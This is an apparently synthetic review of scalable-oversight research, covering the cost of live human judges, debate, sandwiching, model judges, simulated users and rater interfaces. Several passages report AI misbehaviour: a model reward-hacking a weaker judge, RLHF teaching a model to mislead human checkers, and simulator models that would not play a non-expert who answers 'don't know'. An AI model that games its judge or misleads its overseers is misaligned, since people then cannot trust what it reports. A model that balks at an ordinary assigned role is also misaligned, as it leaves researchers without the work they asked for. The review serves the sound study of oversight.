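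Tools are easy to reuse when customers want the same kind of work. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that AI labs and other businesses draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure at Mercor. Live experiments are most likely to be able to reuse the tools that find judges, pay them, record their decisions and notify them when it's their turn. The page a judge sees may change every week, as Ought's experiments did.

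Software alone may not support a business either. Snorkel's growth came after it switched from selling software to selling data. Its software customers had different needs from debate researchers, so the comparison is rough, but a grant-funded open-source tool seems more viable than a start-up selling licences to twenty small labs.

Existing vendors could probably supply live judges. They have the workers, who by their own accounts respond quickly, and Surge says it was already building interfaces for customers in 2022. But vendors have little reason to take on such work. Mercor has more than 100 customers and $3 billion in annualised sales, so its average customer pays it up to about $30 million a year. The company is looking for growth among large businesses, and Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it plans an Asian office to attract clients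 that include Chinese AI developers. A group with $13,000 for debate judges can't compete with customers of that size for a manager's attention.

Demand for live feedback is small, so a specialist would probably face little competition but would struggle to make money. If a large developer started ordering live debates by the thousand, the established vendors would probably offer them too. A specialist is therefore a poor investment for someone who hopes to build the next Mercor, but a reasonable one for a philanthropic funder who wants more debate and amplification experiments.

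The funder could buy judges' time in bulk from an existing vendor and share it among several research groups, which would also split the pay for idle time. At $100 an hour, the price of Lambert's typical contract would buy 5,000 hours, enough for five judges to work 20 hours a week for 50 weeks. If the vendor kept 30–40%, as Micro1 appears to, the judges would receive $60–70 an hour.

The contract would have to name the judges, require the vendor to give notice before replacing them, pay for waiting time, and let researchers talk to the judges directly and publish the results. Most of these terms differ from how workers describe current projects, so the vendor might charge more. The judges would also need ordinary batch work between debates, which the same vendor could provide.

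## Experiments that put people inside debate and decomposition

The 5,000 hours of judging in that contract are about thirty times the amount in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). That study analysed 896 sessions in which a person questioned one or two AI systems about a claim and then gave a verdict. A session took about 11 minutes, so the judging came to roughly 164 hours.

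These experiments test whether a protocol helps people reach the right answer. Very few then train a model on what people decided, so researchers have little experience of the waits that would occur in a training run. Researchers who want to train on verdicts have mostly used model judges.

### Sandwiching

To test a protocol, researchers need questions that the judges couldn't answer alone but whose answers somebody knows. In the usual arrangement, called sandwiching, non-experts use the protocol to supervise a model, and experts check the outcome. For example, someone with no medical training might question a model about a surgical problem, and a surgeon would then mark the non-expert's final answer. The model sits between the two people because it knows more than the non-expert, but the surgeon can still tell when it is wrong.

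Experts seldom take part live. Most studies use questions with known answers, so nobody has to wait for an expert, but this rules out questions that nobody can answer yet. The answer key can also be wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote their own true and false statements from specialist sources, and they note that no domain expert verified them.

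Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants chatted with a language model about difficult questions and did better than either they or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those conversations and found that participants who took more than one turn with the model were less likely to answer factual exam questions correctly. People may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy would do better than either the person or the model alone, but it gets less useful as models learn what people know.

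Recchia and colleagues chose questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, chatted with an OpenAI model from 2023, and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

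Participants' final answers were right 71% of the time. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which is close to a one-turn debate. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, though they did better than the other participants when the model was wrong.

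The transcripts partly explain this. The model's own answer was wrong on 192 questions, one per participant, and participants still got 72 of those right. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of the 192, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions.

A second experiment gave people long written answers from the model and let them search the web. They became more confident in the model's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong.

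### People as judges of debates

The first human debate experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write debates of one or two turns about the possible answers. The debates didn't make other people significantly better at choosing the right answer.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates in which two debaters could read a passage but the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations they selected. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. People filled every role, so a debate could move only as fast as three people could read and write. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy.

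Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges who couldn't see the passage reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate. But hiding the passage makes it easy for debate to help, because debaters can quote the decisive sentence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage weakens when judges can read the passage.

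Neither these QuALITY experiments with people nor the three more recent studies in this table trained a model on the judges' verdicts.

| | Recchia and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Law, medicine and Lojban grammar | 121 claims about COVID-19 | 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies and discoveries |
| People | 192 from Prolific | 68, chosen from 650 candidates on Prolific | 507 kept out of about 690 from Prolific |
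| What the judge did | Chatted freely with one model | Took turns with two model debaters for three rounds and could question either | Read a finished debate of three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn |
| Time or pay | About 7 minutes per question; £18.16 per person | About 11 minutes per session | £16.93 an hour for the main debate group |
| Result | 71% right, against 75% for the model alone | 70% right after debate, 60% after consultancy | 58% right after debate, up from 41%; 49% after consultancy |

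Rahman and colleagues wanted judges with strong opinions, so they recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both debaters were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could cite reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debate and fell slightly after consultancy. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancy sessions and 9% of debate sessions. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller and could have been due to chance.

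These sessions were interactive, but each judge waited only for software. It isn't clear that the judges' questions helped, because nobody in the study judged the same debates without asking any. Elasky and colleagues let a model judge ask questions and saw no significant effect on accuracy, which they say agrees with Khan and colleagues' findings. If the same holds for people, judges could read finished debates in a batch.

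Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, play both debaters. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for research and then decided supersonic flight wasn't viable. The honest debater brought up Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Writing at the same time, without seeing this argument, the other debater argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

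In the main group, 92 people each read one debate. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it, which raised the number of right answers from 38 to 53, a statistically significant change. But random guessing would produce about 46 right answers, and with only 92 people, 53 isn't clearly better than that. The group started below chance partly because Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of each group held a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

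Two other groups in the study also read one debate each before discussing it. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, compared with 16 in the main group, and neither smaller gain was significant. The average across all three groups, about 10 points, is probably a better estimate of the effect of reading a debate than the main group's 16.

The comparison with consultancy is weaker still. After consultancy, 80 people were right 49% of the time, nine points below the debate group, but a gap that large could easily be chance with so few people. Consultancy did raise people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly.

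### Live discussion and separate votes

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges should talk to each other. Groups of two to four judges read the same debate and then discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. This is the part of their work most like the interactive pipelines that researchers have found hard to build, because several people had to be online at once. An author had to be present in every room to open the session and encourage everyone to speak. The team also adjusted pay during the project, partly to get people to turn up on time.

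The discussion didn't improve judges' accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% afterwards. In another version, a person discussed the debate with two language models, and accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues grouped judges who had read the same debate into threes afterward and took each group's majority answer. These groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by the judges' confidence. Single judges in a similar pool were right 61.3% of the time, so voting added between one and four points, a small gain that didn't require the judges to meet.

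A team can also drop the judgements people were unsure about. Among judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate, 75% were right. Only 28% of judgements reached that level, so a team would have to collect about 360 to get 100 labels of this quality. The extra judgements only add cost in batch labelling, but when each step depends on the one before, every unsure answer would delay the next step while someone found another judge.

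### People inside decomposition

There are fewer experiments on factored cognition and amplification. Ought's reading-comprehension experiments involved no model at all.

The main example of people giving feedback during training is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Novels are too long for raters to read for every comparison, so the model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. Raters wrote or compared summaries for one step at a time, and could check each summary against a text short enough to read.

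The results are too old to show what models can do now. People who had read the books gave the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, about the average for human-written ones, only 5% of the time, and 5 out of 7 another 15% of the time.

The way Wu and colleagues organised the work has aged better. A fixed procedure split up the book, so no rater had to decide what to ask next. The model wrote the lower-level summaries, so a rater working near the top of the tree of summaries didn't have to wait for raters at the bottom. This let the team train on a deep decomposition using ordinary comparisons.

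The drawback is that people could not choose how to split the task. That works for a book, which is read in order and divides easily into sections. It would work less well for the design document in the amplification example, where the person has to notice which risk deserves a closer look. Even with a book, someone who reads only summaries can miss a detail from chapter 2 that seemed unimportant at the time but explains the ending.

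### What it costs to change the rules

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described their progress on debate at OpenAI. They ran debates between people, looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to prevent them, and repeated the process. One problem was that dishonest debaters kept their claims vague and shifted their meaning when challenged. Barnes and Christiano responded with a form of cross-examination in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent that hasn't heard the later arguments. Unlike an AI system, a person can't be copied, so testing this rule with human debaters takes some improvisation.

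After months of improving the rules, they found a problem that they couldn't fix as easily. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that no one in the debate can locate. The honest debater can say that the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the faulty step. This problem came to light only because people were trying hard to win, which is a good reason to run such experiments.

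Ought also kept changing its set-up. None of the studies here reports how many drafts its rules went through, but the resources needed to start again are easy to estimate from the recent studies.

Participants in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial, 29 minutes on the four questions and 18 minutes on tests afterwards. More than half of the paid time went on something other than judging. Paying all 192 people cost about £3,500 before platform fees. If a team changes a rule halfway through because it turns out to be confusing, it can't pool the answers from before and after the change, and has to pay most of that cost again.

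Each new version of the rules may also need new judges, since those who learned the old rules could carry their habits over. Rahman and colleagues screened nearly ten candidates for each judge they kept. Testing five versions of the rules with new judges each time would mean screening more than 3,000 people.

Small effects make this worse. Carro and colleagues asked 89 people to read a debate on one subtopic and then answer a question about a related one. They answered correctly 58% of the time, but the true figure could plausibly be between 49% and 67%. A team comparing two similar sets of rules would need to narrow that range by at least half, and halving it would take about four times as many people. A researcher who tries a change on ten people will usually learn whether they understood it, but not whether it made them more accurate.

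Careless or confused participants matter more when judges depend on each other. Carro and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the people they recruited, mostly for failing an attention check or finishing too fast, but also to balance the groups. If a quarter of people fail such checks, there is only a 42% chance that everyone in a group of three passes.

### Model judges

Using models as judges avoids nearly all of this time and expense. A researcher can change a rule, rerun a thousand debates and read the results the same day. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from model judges, about 150 times as many as they collected from people.

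Google DeepMind researchers replaced human judges with weaker language models on a large scale in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). The weaker models judged stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate helped less consistently and often did no better than letting the judge answer directly.

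Elasky and colleagues looked for the reason using a version of debate in which a proposer answers a programming problem or a logic puzzle and a critic agrees or disagrees. A weaker model judges whether the answer is right. They tested five pairs of models and scored the judges on both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two.

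For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one of the pairs that didn't benefit. The judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. With a critic, it summarised the disagreement instead of working out who was right.

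Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairs that benefited. These results come from model judges on problems that a program can check. If they held for human judges, human pipelines would be easier to run, because the answer and one critique could be ready before the judge arrives, and the judge would only have to read and decide. But a person may need a rebuttal to see why a confident critique is wrong, and the extra turns might be more useful in training than for a single verdict.

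In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker, unchanging model that judged its answers. When the judge saw only the answer, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is called reward hacking.

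They then trained the same model to play a critic, Bob, who wins when the judge rejects the answer. With Bob, the judge stayed about as reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Adding Bob raised the peak by only about two points, but accuracy held up as training continued, which matters more when nobody has an answer key for deciding when to stop.

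In the first version of the game, Bob's critiques grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and Bob won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a limit of up to 150 words, which also stopped Bob from explaining some points properly. Rules also need changing when the judges are models, but the researchers could find the fault, change the limit and train again without recruiting anyone.

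The experiment would be hard to repeat with people. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each answer, and the reward was their average. At 11 minutes per session, as in Rahman and colleagues' study, eight human verdicts on one answer would take a total of almost an hour and a half.

### Simulated users

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced people in a decomposition task. A user asks for a website in one line, such as a site for sharing recipes. The system breaks the request into a tree of smaller decisions and asks mostly multiple-choice questions about each. Users can also reply that they don't care or don't know. One person and a model take turns, and the person's answers change which questions come later, so the feedback is fully interactive.

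The users were nearly always simulated. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, received a detailed description of the finished website and answered as if it were a non-expert who wanted it. Another model then scored how many of the hidden requirements appeared in the final plan. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the plans, the score rose from 0.359 after an ordinary conversation to 0.554, the 54% improvement Zhou and colleagues advertise. But the ordinary conversation was an unusually weak baseline in this case. The improvement was 19% over a Google coding tool that asked no questions and scored 0.464.

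Zhou and colleagues then trained the questioning model with reinforcement learning. One version lost reward each time the simulated user said it didn't care about a question, and its average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the hidden requirements raised the score to 0.559, but a real user's requirements wouldn't be available for training.

The abstract calls the training signal "online user feedback". The signal was online because it came from the current model's conversations, but users didn't provide it. The test with a real user involved one non-expert and ten websites. The plans improved as that person answered more questions, which is encouraging, but a test with one person can't show how much users differ.

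Zhou and colleagues checked the simulator against people. Two human annotators chose the same answer 72% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 matched people 68% of the time, and the smaller model that stood in for users during training matched them 71% of the time. The simulators' test seems to have been easier, though, because Zhou and colleagues scored them against the answers on which the annotators agreed, which were probably the clearer cases. Another person might well do better than 72% on those.

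The simulator also had to answer "don't know" or "don't care" as a non-expert would, because those replies were part of the training signal. Zhou and colleagues tried Claude and GPT-5 in the role and found that neither would do this, so a more capable simulator would have made the experiment worse.

### Do model judges err as people do?

Three of the debate studies used both people and models as judges. The table shows the share of correct verdicts, with the baseline where there is one.

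| Study | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (2024), passage hidden | 60% without debate, 88% with it | 48% without debate, 76% with it |
| Rahman and colleagues, after debate | 70.1% | 69.8%; 78.5% when told to play people with particular backgrounds and beliefs |
| Carro and colleagues, no beliefs assigned to models | 41% before, 58% after | GPT-5.2: 85% before, 90% after; Claude Sonnet 4: 85% before, 79% after |
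| Carro and colleagues, judges with a false general belief | 20% before, 44% after | Claude Sonnet 4: 13% before, 8% after; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4% before, 20% after |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate helped people and models by 28 points each. Neither could have known the answers, because the questions were about a passage they hadn't seen. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the models already knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate, and they could abandon something they knew after reading a persuasive wrong argument.

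Rahman and colleagues suggest that models playing people could supervise advanced AI systems, since they were right more often than the people were. That may be reasonable if the aim is to get good verdicts on claims like these. But greater accuracy doesn't make them good substitutes for people in research on human judgement, where a substitute should make the mistakes that people make. Ordinary models were about as accurate as people (69.8% against 70.1%), but that doesn't show that they made the same mistakes either. Two judges who are each right on 70% of true-or-false claims might agree on all of them, or on as few as 40%.

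The last row of the table is the clearest warning about using a model to simulate people. People who started with a false belief often changed their minds after reading a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold the same sort of belief, became slightly more wrong. Carro and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they told the model both to stay in character and to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason. But any simulation of a mistaken person needs some version of both instructions.

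Panels of models also behaved differently from groups of people. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, the one in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Requiring the copies to agree raised the minority's rate to 54% and made the panel less accurate. Few people in the chat rooms changed their answers, and about as many moved towards the correct answer as away from it. The human groups didn't have to agree, so they can be fairly compared only with the model panel that didn't have to either.

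*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), from the same research group a year earlier, used only a model judge and listed the lack of human judges as a limitation. The later results support that caution, since a team that first tested debate on Claude Sonnet 4 might have given up on it before trying it on people, while a team that used GPT-5.2 would have carried on.

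Model judges are more dependable for finding flawed debate rules than for choosing between rules that work. If the critic can win every debate by writing more, a team should fix that before paying people to read the critiques. But a new rule that makes no difference to a model judge might still help people, and a team that discards it to save money won't find out. A cheaper compromise is to run many debates with several different model judges, then send people the ones where the models disagree or change their verdicts, which people can judge in batches.

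Training is harder to split up in this way. A debater trained against a model judge learns to exploit that judge's weaknesses, such as a bias toward long critiques, and one trained against people would learn to exploit theirs, perhaps with confident statements about topics they can't check. Verdicts on existing debates can't show which tricks it would learn. To find out, researchers would need people to keep judging while the debaters changed, and none of these studies has tried that.

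## Interface studies: what helps raters judge well, and what it costs in time

The judges in the debate experiments mostly read plain text, as raters do when they compare two answers. A better interface might help them judge well without changing the debate rules. In recent experiments, some new designs made people more accurate but usually slower, while others made people worse at catching an AI's mistakes.

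### Accuracy and agreement

To compare interfaces, researchers have to measure supervision quality. The most direct measure is accuracy, the share of raters' answers that match known correct ones. In a simulated robot task, for example, a formula gives every movement its true score, so a program can check each comparison a rater makes.

Few real tasks come with an answer key, so researchers often measure raters' accuracy by how often they agree with experts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had three trained fact-checkers rate whether each sentence written by Google's chatbot Gemini was true, and took the majority answer as correct. This method counts raters as wrong when they notice something the fact-checkers missed.

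Agreement between raters is cheaper to measure than accuracy because it requires no answer key or experts, but it can be high even when accuracy is low. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 60 of them. Ann always picks the longer one. Ben does too, except in five pairs where he notices the shorter one is better. They agree on 95 pairs, but Ann is right on only 60 and Ben on 65.

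Correcting for chance doesn't help. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the longer answer appears equally often on the left and the right, two people clicking at random would agree half the time. Ann and Ben's 95% agreement therefore gives a kappa of (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two careful raters who are each right on 85% of pairs, and who make their mistakes independently, would agree on only 74.5% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²), for a kappa of 0.49, so a team that selected raters for their agreement would choose Ann and Ben over them.

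### What most raters see

Shi's *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) compares six interfaces and argues that researchers usually treat interfaces as an implementation detail. Three of the six come from well-known training projects: the 2017 robot and Atari experiments, Anthropic's helpful assistant, and InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. In these three, raters see clips or texts and record a choice, without what Shi calls an interactive display.

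InstructGPT's rating page collected more comparisons from each rater by showing four to nine answers to one prompt and asking for a ranking. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons (9 × 8 / 2), though they are worth less than 36 separate ones because they overlap so much. OpenAI kept all the comparisons from a prompt together during training to reduce overfitting.

The other three interfaces are research prototypes, and Shi helped build two of them. The list, which Shi describes as preliminary, doesn't cover the custom pages that vendors build for their customers. Still, showing two texts side by side is a fair baseline for testing better interfaces.

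### Splitting answers into claims

One of those prototypes, DxHF, is designed to make long answers easier to compare. A language model breaks each answer into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The interface fades claims that have little to do with the user's question and links similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the original texts.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) recruited 160 people from Prolific to test their DxHF interface. Each person made five comparisons on a plain page and five with DxHF, and half the group started with each. They chose the correct answer 61.6% of the time on the plain page and 66.3% of the time with DxHF, but each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Among people who did not say they were completely certain, the gain in accuracy was 6.4 percentage points.

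The experiment counted an answer as correct if Anthropic's earlier raters had preferred it. So it shows that DxHF brings people's choices closer to those raters' choices, which isn't quite the same as better judgement. If the earlier raters favoured longer answers, participants who did the same would be scored as more accurate. Shi, Cheng and colleagues tried to limit this by leaving out pairs of answers whose lengths differed by more than 30 words.

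The 800 judgements on each page also covered only ten pairs of answers, none of which required specialist knowledge. Ten different pairs might give a larger or smaller gain.

It isn't clear which part of DxHF helps, because the differences between versions in a follow-up study were so small that they could easily be chance. In that study, 36 people made three comparisons with each of three versions, or 108 comparisons per version. Their accuracy rates correspond to 72 correct answers with the full design, 71 without the links and 68 without the fading.

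Some participants found the extra information distracting when the question was simple. Another warned that a rater might read only the claims and miss the overall impression of a text. Shi, Cheng and colleagues accept that DxHF suits factual comparisons better than judgements of tone or coherence. The language model that splits the text could also bias raters, since it affects which points they notice.

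### Comparing whole groups

Raters can also save time by judging many outputs at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a page that arranges clips of a simulated robot in a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. The rater picks two groups of clips, removes any that don't belong, and chooses the better group.

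The software turns that choice into several preferences. If one group has eight clips and the other has five, it creates eight pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. An earlier tool would create all 40 possible pairs. When Kompatscher and colleagues tried using all possible pairs, the robots often got stuck with poor behaviour.

Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work tested the page on Hopper, the one-legged robot. Each spent 21 minutes giving feedback with the group page and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. The group page produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of its preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. It therefore produced about 91% more correct preferences.

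Data collection was online, with the person waiting about two minutes after every three minutes of feedback while the software retrained the robot and made new clips. Keeping a person in the loop this way is easy with a small robot model.

Counting preferences overstates the benefit of the group page, because eight preferences from one decision contain less information than eight separate decisions. Kompatscher and colleagues tested this with simulated users who all supplied the same number of preferences. The robots did worse with groups chosen by software than with ordinary pairs, and somewhat better with groups chosen by the simulated user, though the second difference could have been due to chance. Most of the group page's value may come from letting people choose what to compare.

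This grouping design would be hard to copy for language models, because a person has to read an essay to know which group it belongs in but can recognise a robot falling over at a glance. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and say the design may not scale to language models. Their participants also found grouping more tiring than choosing between two clips.

### Showing raters what an AI found

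OpenAI's CriticGPT, introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to help raters by giving them an AI's opinion. It wrote critiques that pointed out bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. A critic that reports more bugs also tends to report more that don't exist, so people can still help by rejecting false alarms.

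In Google DeepMind's complementarity study, Jain and colleagues investigated which parts of an AI's help are useful. They built a fact-checking model that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, discarded badly formatted attempts, and measured its confidence by how often the remaining attempts reached the same verdict.

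The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters from Prolific. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' votes for those sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

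They then gave separate groups of about 72 people different parts of the model's output. The table shows individuals' accuracy on the 280 hard sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All hard sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
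| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Only search results with selected quotations gave a significant overall improvement. The model's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the model was right, but also led them to abandon correct answers when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score to the full output didn't prevent this. People also relied too much on the AI when they saw a verdict and confidence score without the reasoning.

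The simplest explanation is that a rater who sees a relevant quotation still has to decide whether it supports the sentence, while one who sees a verdict can just accept it. Search results without selected quotations didn't help, perhaps because people ignored them. The opposing outputs, which amount to a one-turn debate, gave raters twice as much text as the next longest version, and the model had not been trained to argue for both sides.

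Every form of help slowed raters down. Across the ten versions of the experiment, including the one without help, raters averaged 14.2 sentences an hour, or just over four minutes per sentence. Offering to double their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right slowed them further but didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. It also didn't stop them from relying too much on the AI's verdicts.

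### Practice can replace the help

Jain and colleagues reached their best result, 91.3%, by combining the model's confident verdicts with votes from people who saw the quotations. Using votes from unassisted people instead gave a result two points lower. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the assisted group was open to all previous participants and some of its members therefore had more practice.

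Results from a later round suggest that practice explains part of the gain. By then, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. Combining their votes with the model's confident verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy, and showing raters the quotations raised this only to 90.5%. On the hard sentences, showing raters the model's full output with its confidence score reduced their individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

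Raters may have improved through experience, or the better ones may have been more likely to return. Either way, keeping the same people improved accuracy nearly as much as the best interface did. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so all the combined figures are probably a little high.

### Catching the AI's mistakes

Two follow-up projects led by Jain tested similar ideas on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On questions where the AI was unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. The rise on questions it had got wrong was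 5.3 points, which could be chance.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. In one version, raters saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order. Votes of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without these answers and 61.7% with them, so showing them seems to have made no difference.

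The change becomes clear after separating the questions Sonnet got right from those it got wrong. Out of every 1,000 questions:

- Sonnet was right on 653. People were right on about 498 of these without help and 545 with it.
- Sonnet was wrong on 347. People were right on about 127 of these without help and 72 with it.

With the help, raters gave 47 more correct answers on cases the AI got right and 55 fewer on cases it got wrong, where a person could have corrected it. The loss matters much more for oversight, because a developer that already has the AI's answer gains nothing when a rater repeats it. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose an interface for people who check an AI's work, and studies should also report accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong.

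Showing alternative answers didn't solve the problem. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people rarely picked the right one. On a set of deception questions, they picked it in only 11% of the cases where they chose from the list.

A form of decomposition had the same weakness. An AI split each question into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. On one set of factual questions it filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Shi, Christ and colleagues caution that the way raters were assigned to groups makes it impossible to prove the help caused these differences, but both forms of help showed the same pattern.

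It is also hard to know when to ask a person. The Gemini study used the AI's confidence to select 280 sentences for people to check and left 85% of the set to software. This saves far more human time than any change to the page. But the approach worked much less well elsewhere. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. Shi, Christ and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and methods, which on average did slightly worse than using the better of people or AI alone. A perfect way of choosing between people and Sonnet would have reached 78%.

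### Answers that only look right

Training a model on raters' choices also reinforces their mistakes. If raters tend to approve wrong answers that sound convincing, training makes such answers more common, just as it made copying more common in OpenAI's 2019 summaries.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After ordinary RLHF, which was not intended to teach deception, the model became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

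Kenton and colleagues later saw similar reward hacking with a model judge, so the problem doesn't depend on tired or careless people. Any judge that can't distinguish a good answer from a convincing imitation will reward both.

An interface can help by making the difference between answers quicker to check. Quotations from the web, for instance, let a rater test a claim that would otherwise take several minutes to look up. But the benefit may fade as the model adapts. A model trained on DxHF comparisons might learn to fill its answers with claims that look relevant in a list, just as one trained on plain comparisons might learn to write long paragraphs.

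### Raters who use chatbots

Some raters use AI even when the interface doesn't provide it. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. In a later experiment they estimated that around 30% of people used one, and they roughly halved that share by asking people not to and by making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste.

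Those estimates are old and come from a writing task that chatbots do well. A rater choosing between two answers only clicks, leaving no text for a detector to examine. Most people know how to get help from a chatbot, and 155 of the 160 participants in the DxHF study had already used ChatGPT.

Chatbot use especially harms majority votes because raters who use the same chatbot make the same mistakes. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. Their majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them paste in an answer from the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time, they always outvote the third, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. Agreement also rises, so the team might think quality has improved.

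The usual checks miss much of this chatbot use. Shi, Cheng and colleagues removed people who spent less than 10 seconds on an answer, which catches random clicking but not someone who waits for a chatbot. Hidden test questions don't help if the chatbot can answer them. Vendors' monitoring software can detect a chatbot opened on a work computer, but not one used on a phone. A team could also mix in questions that popular chatbots get wrong and look for people who repeat the mistakes, though it would have to replace the questions as chatbots improve.

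### When a slower interface is worth it

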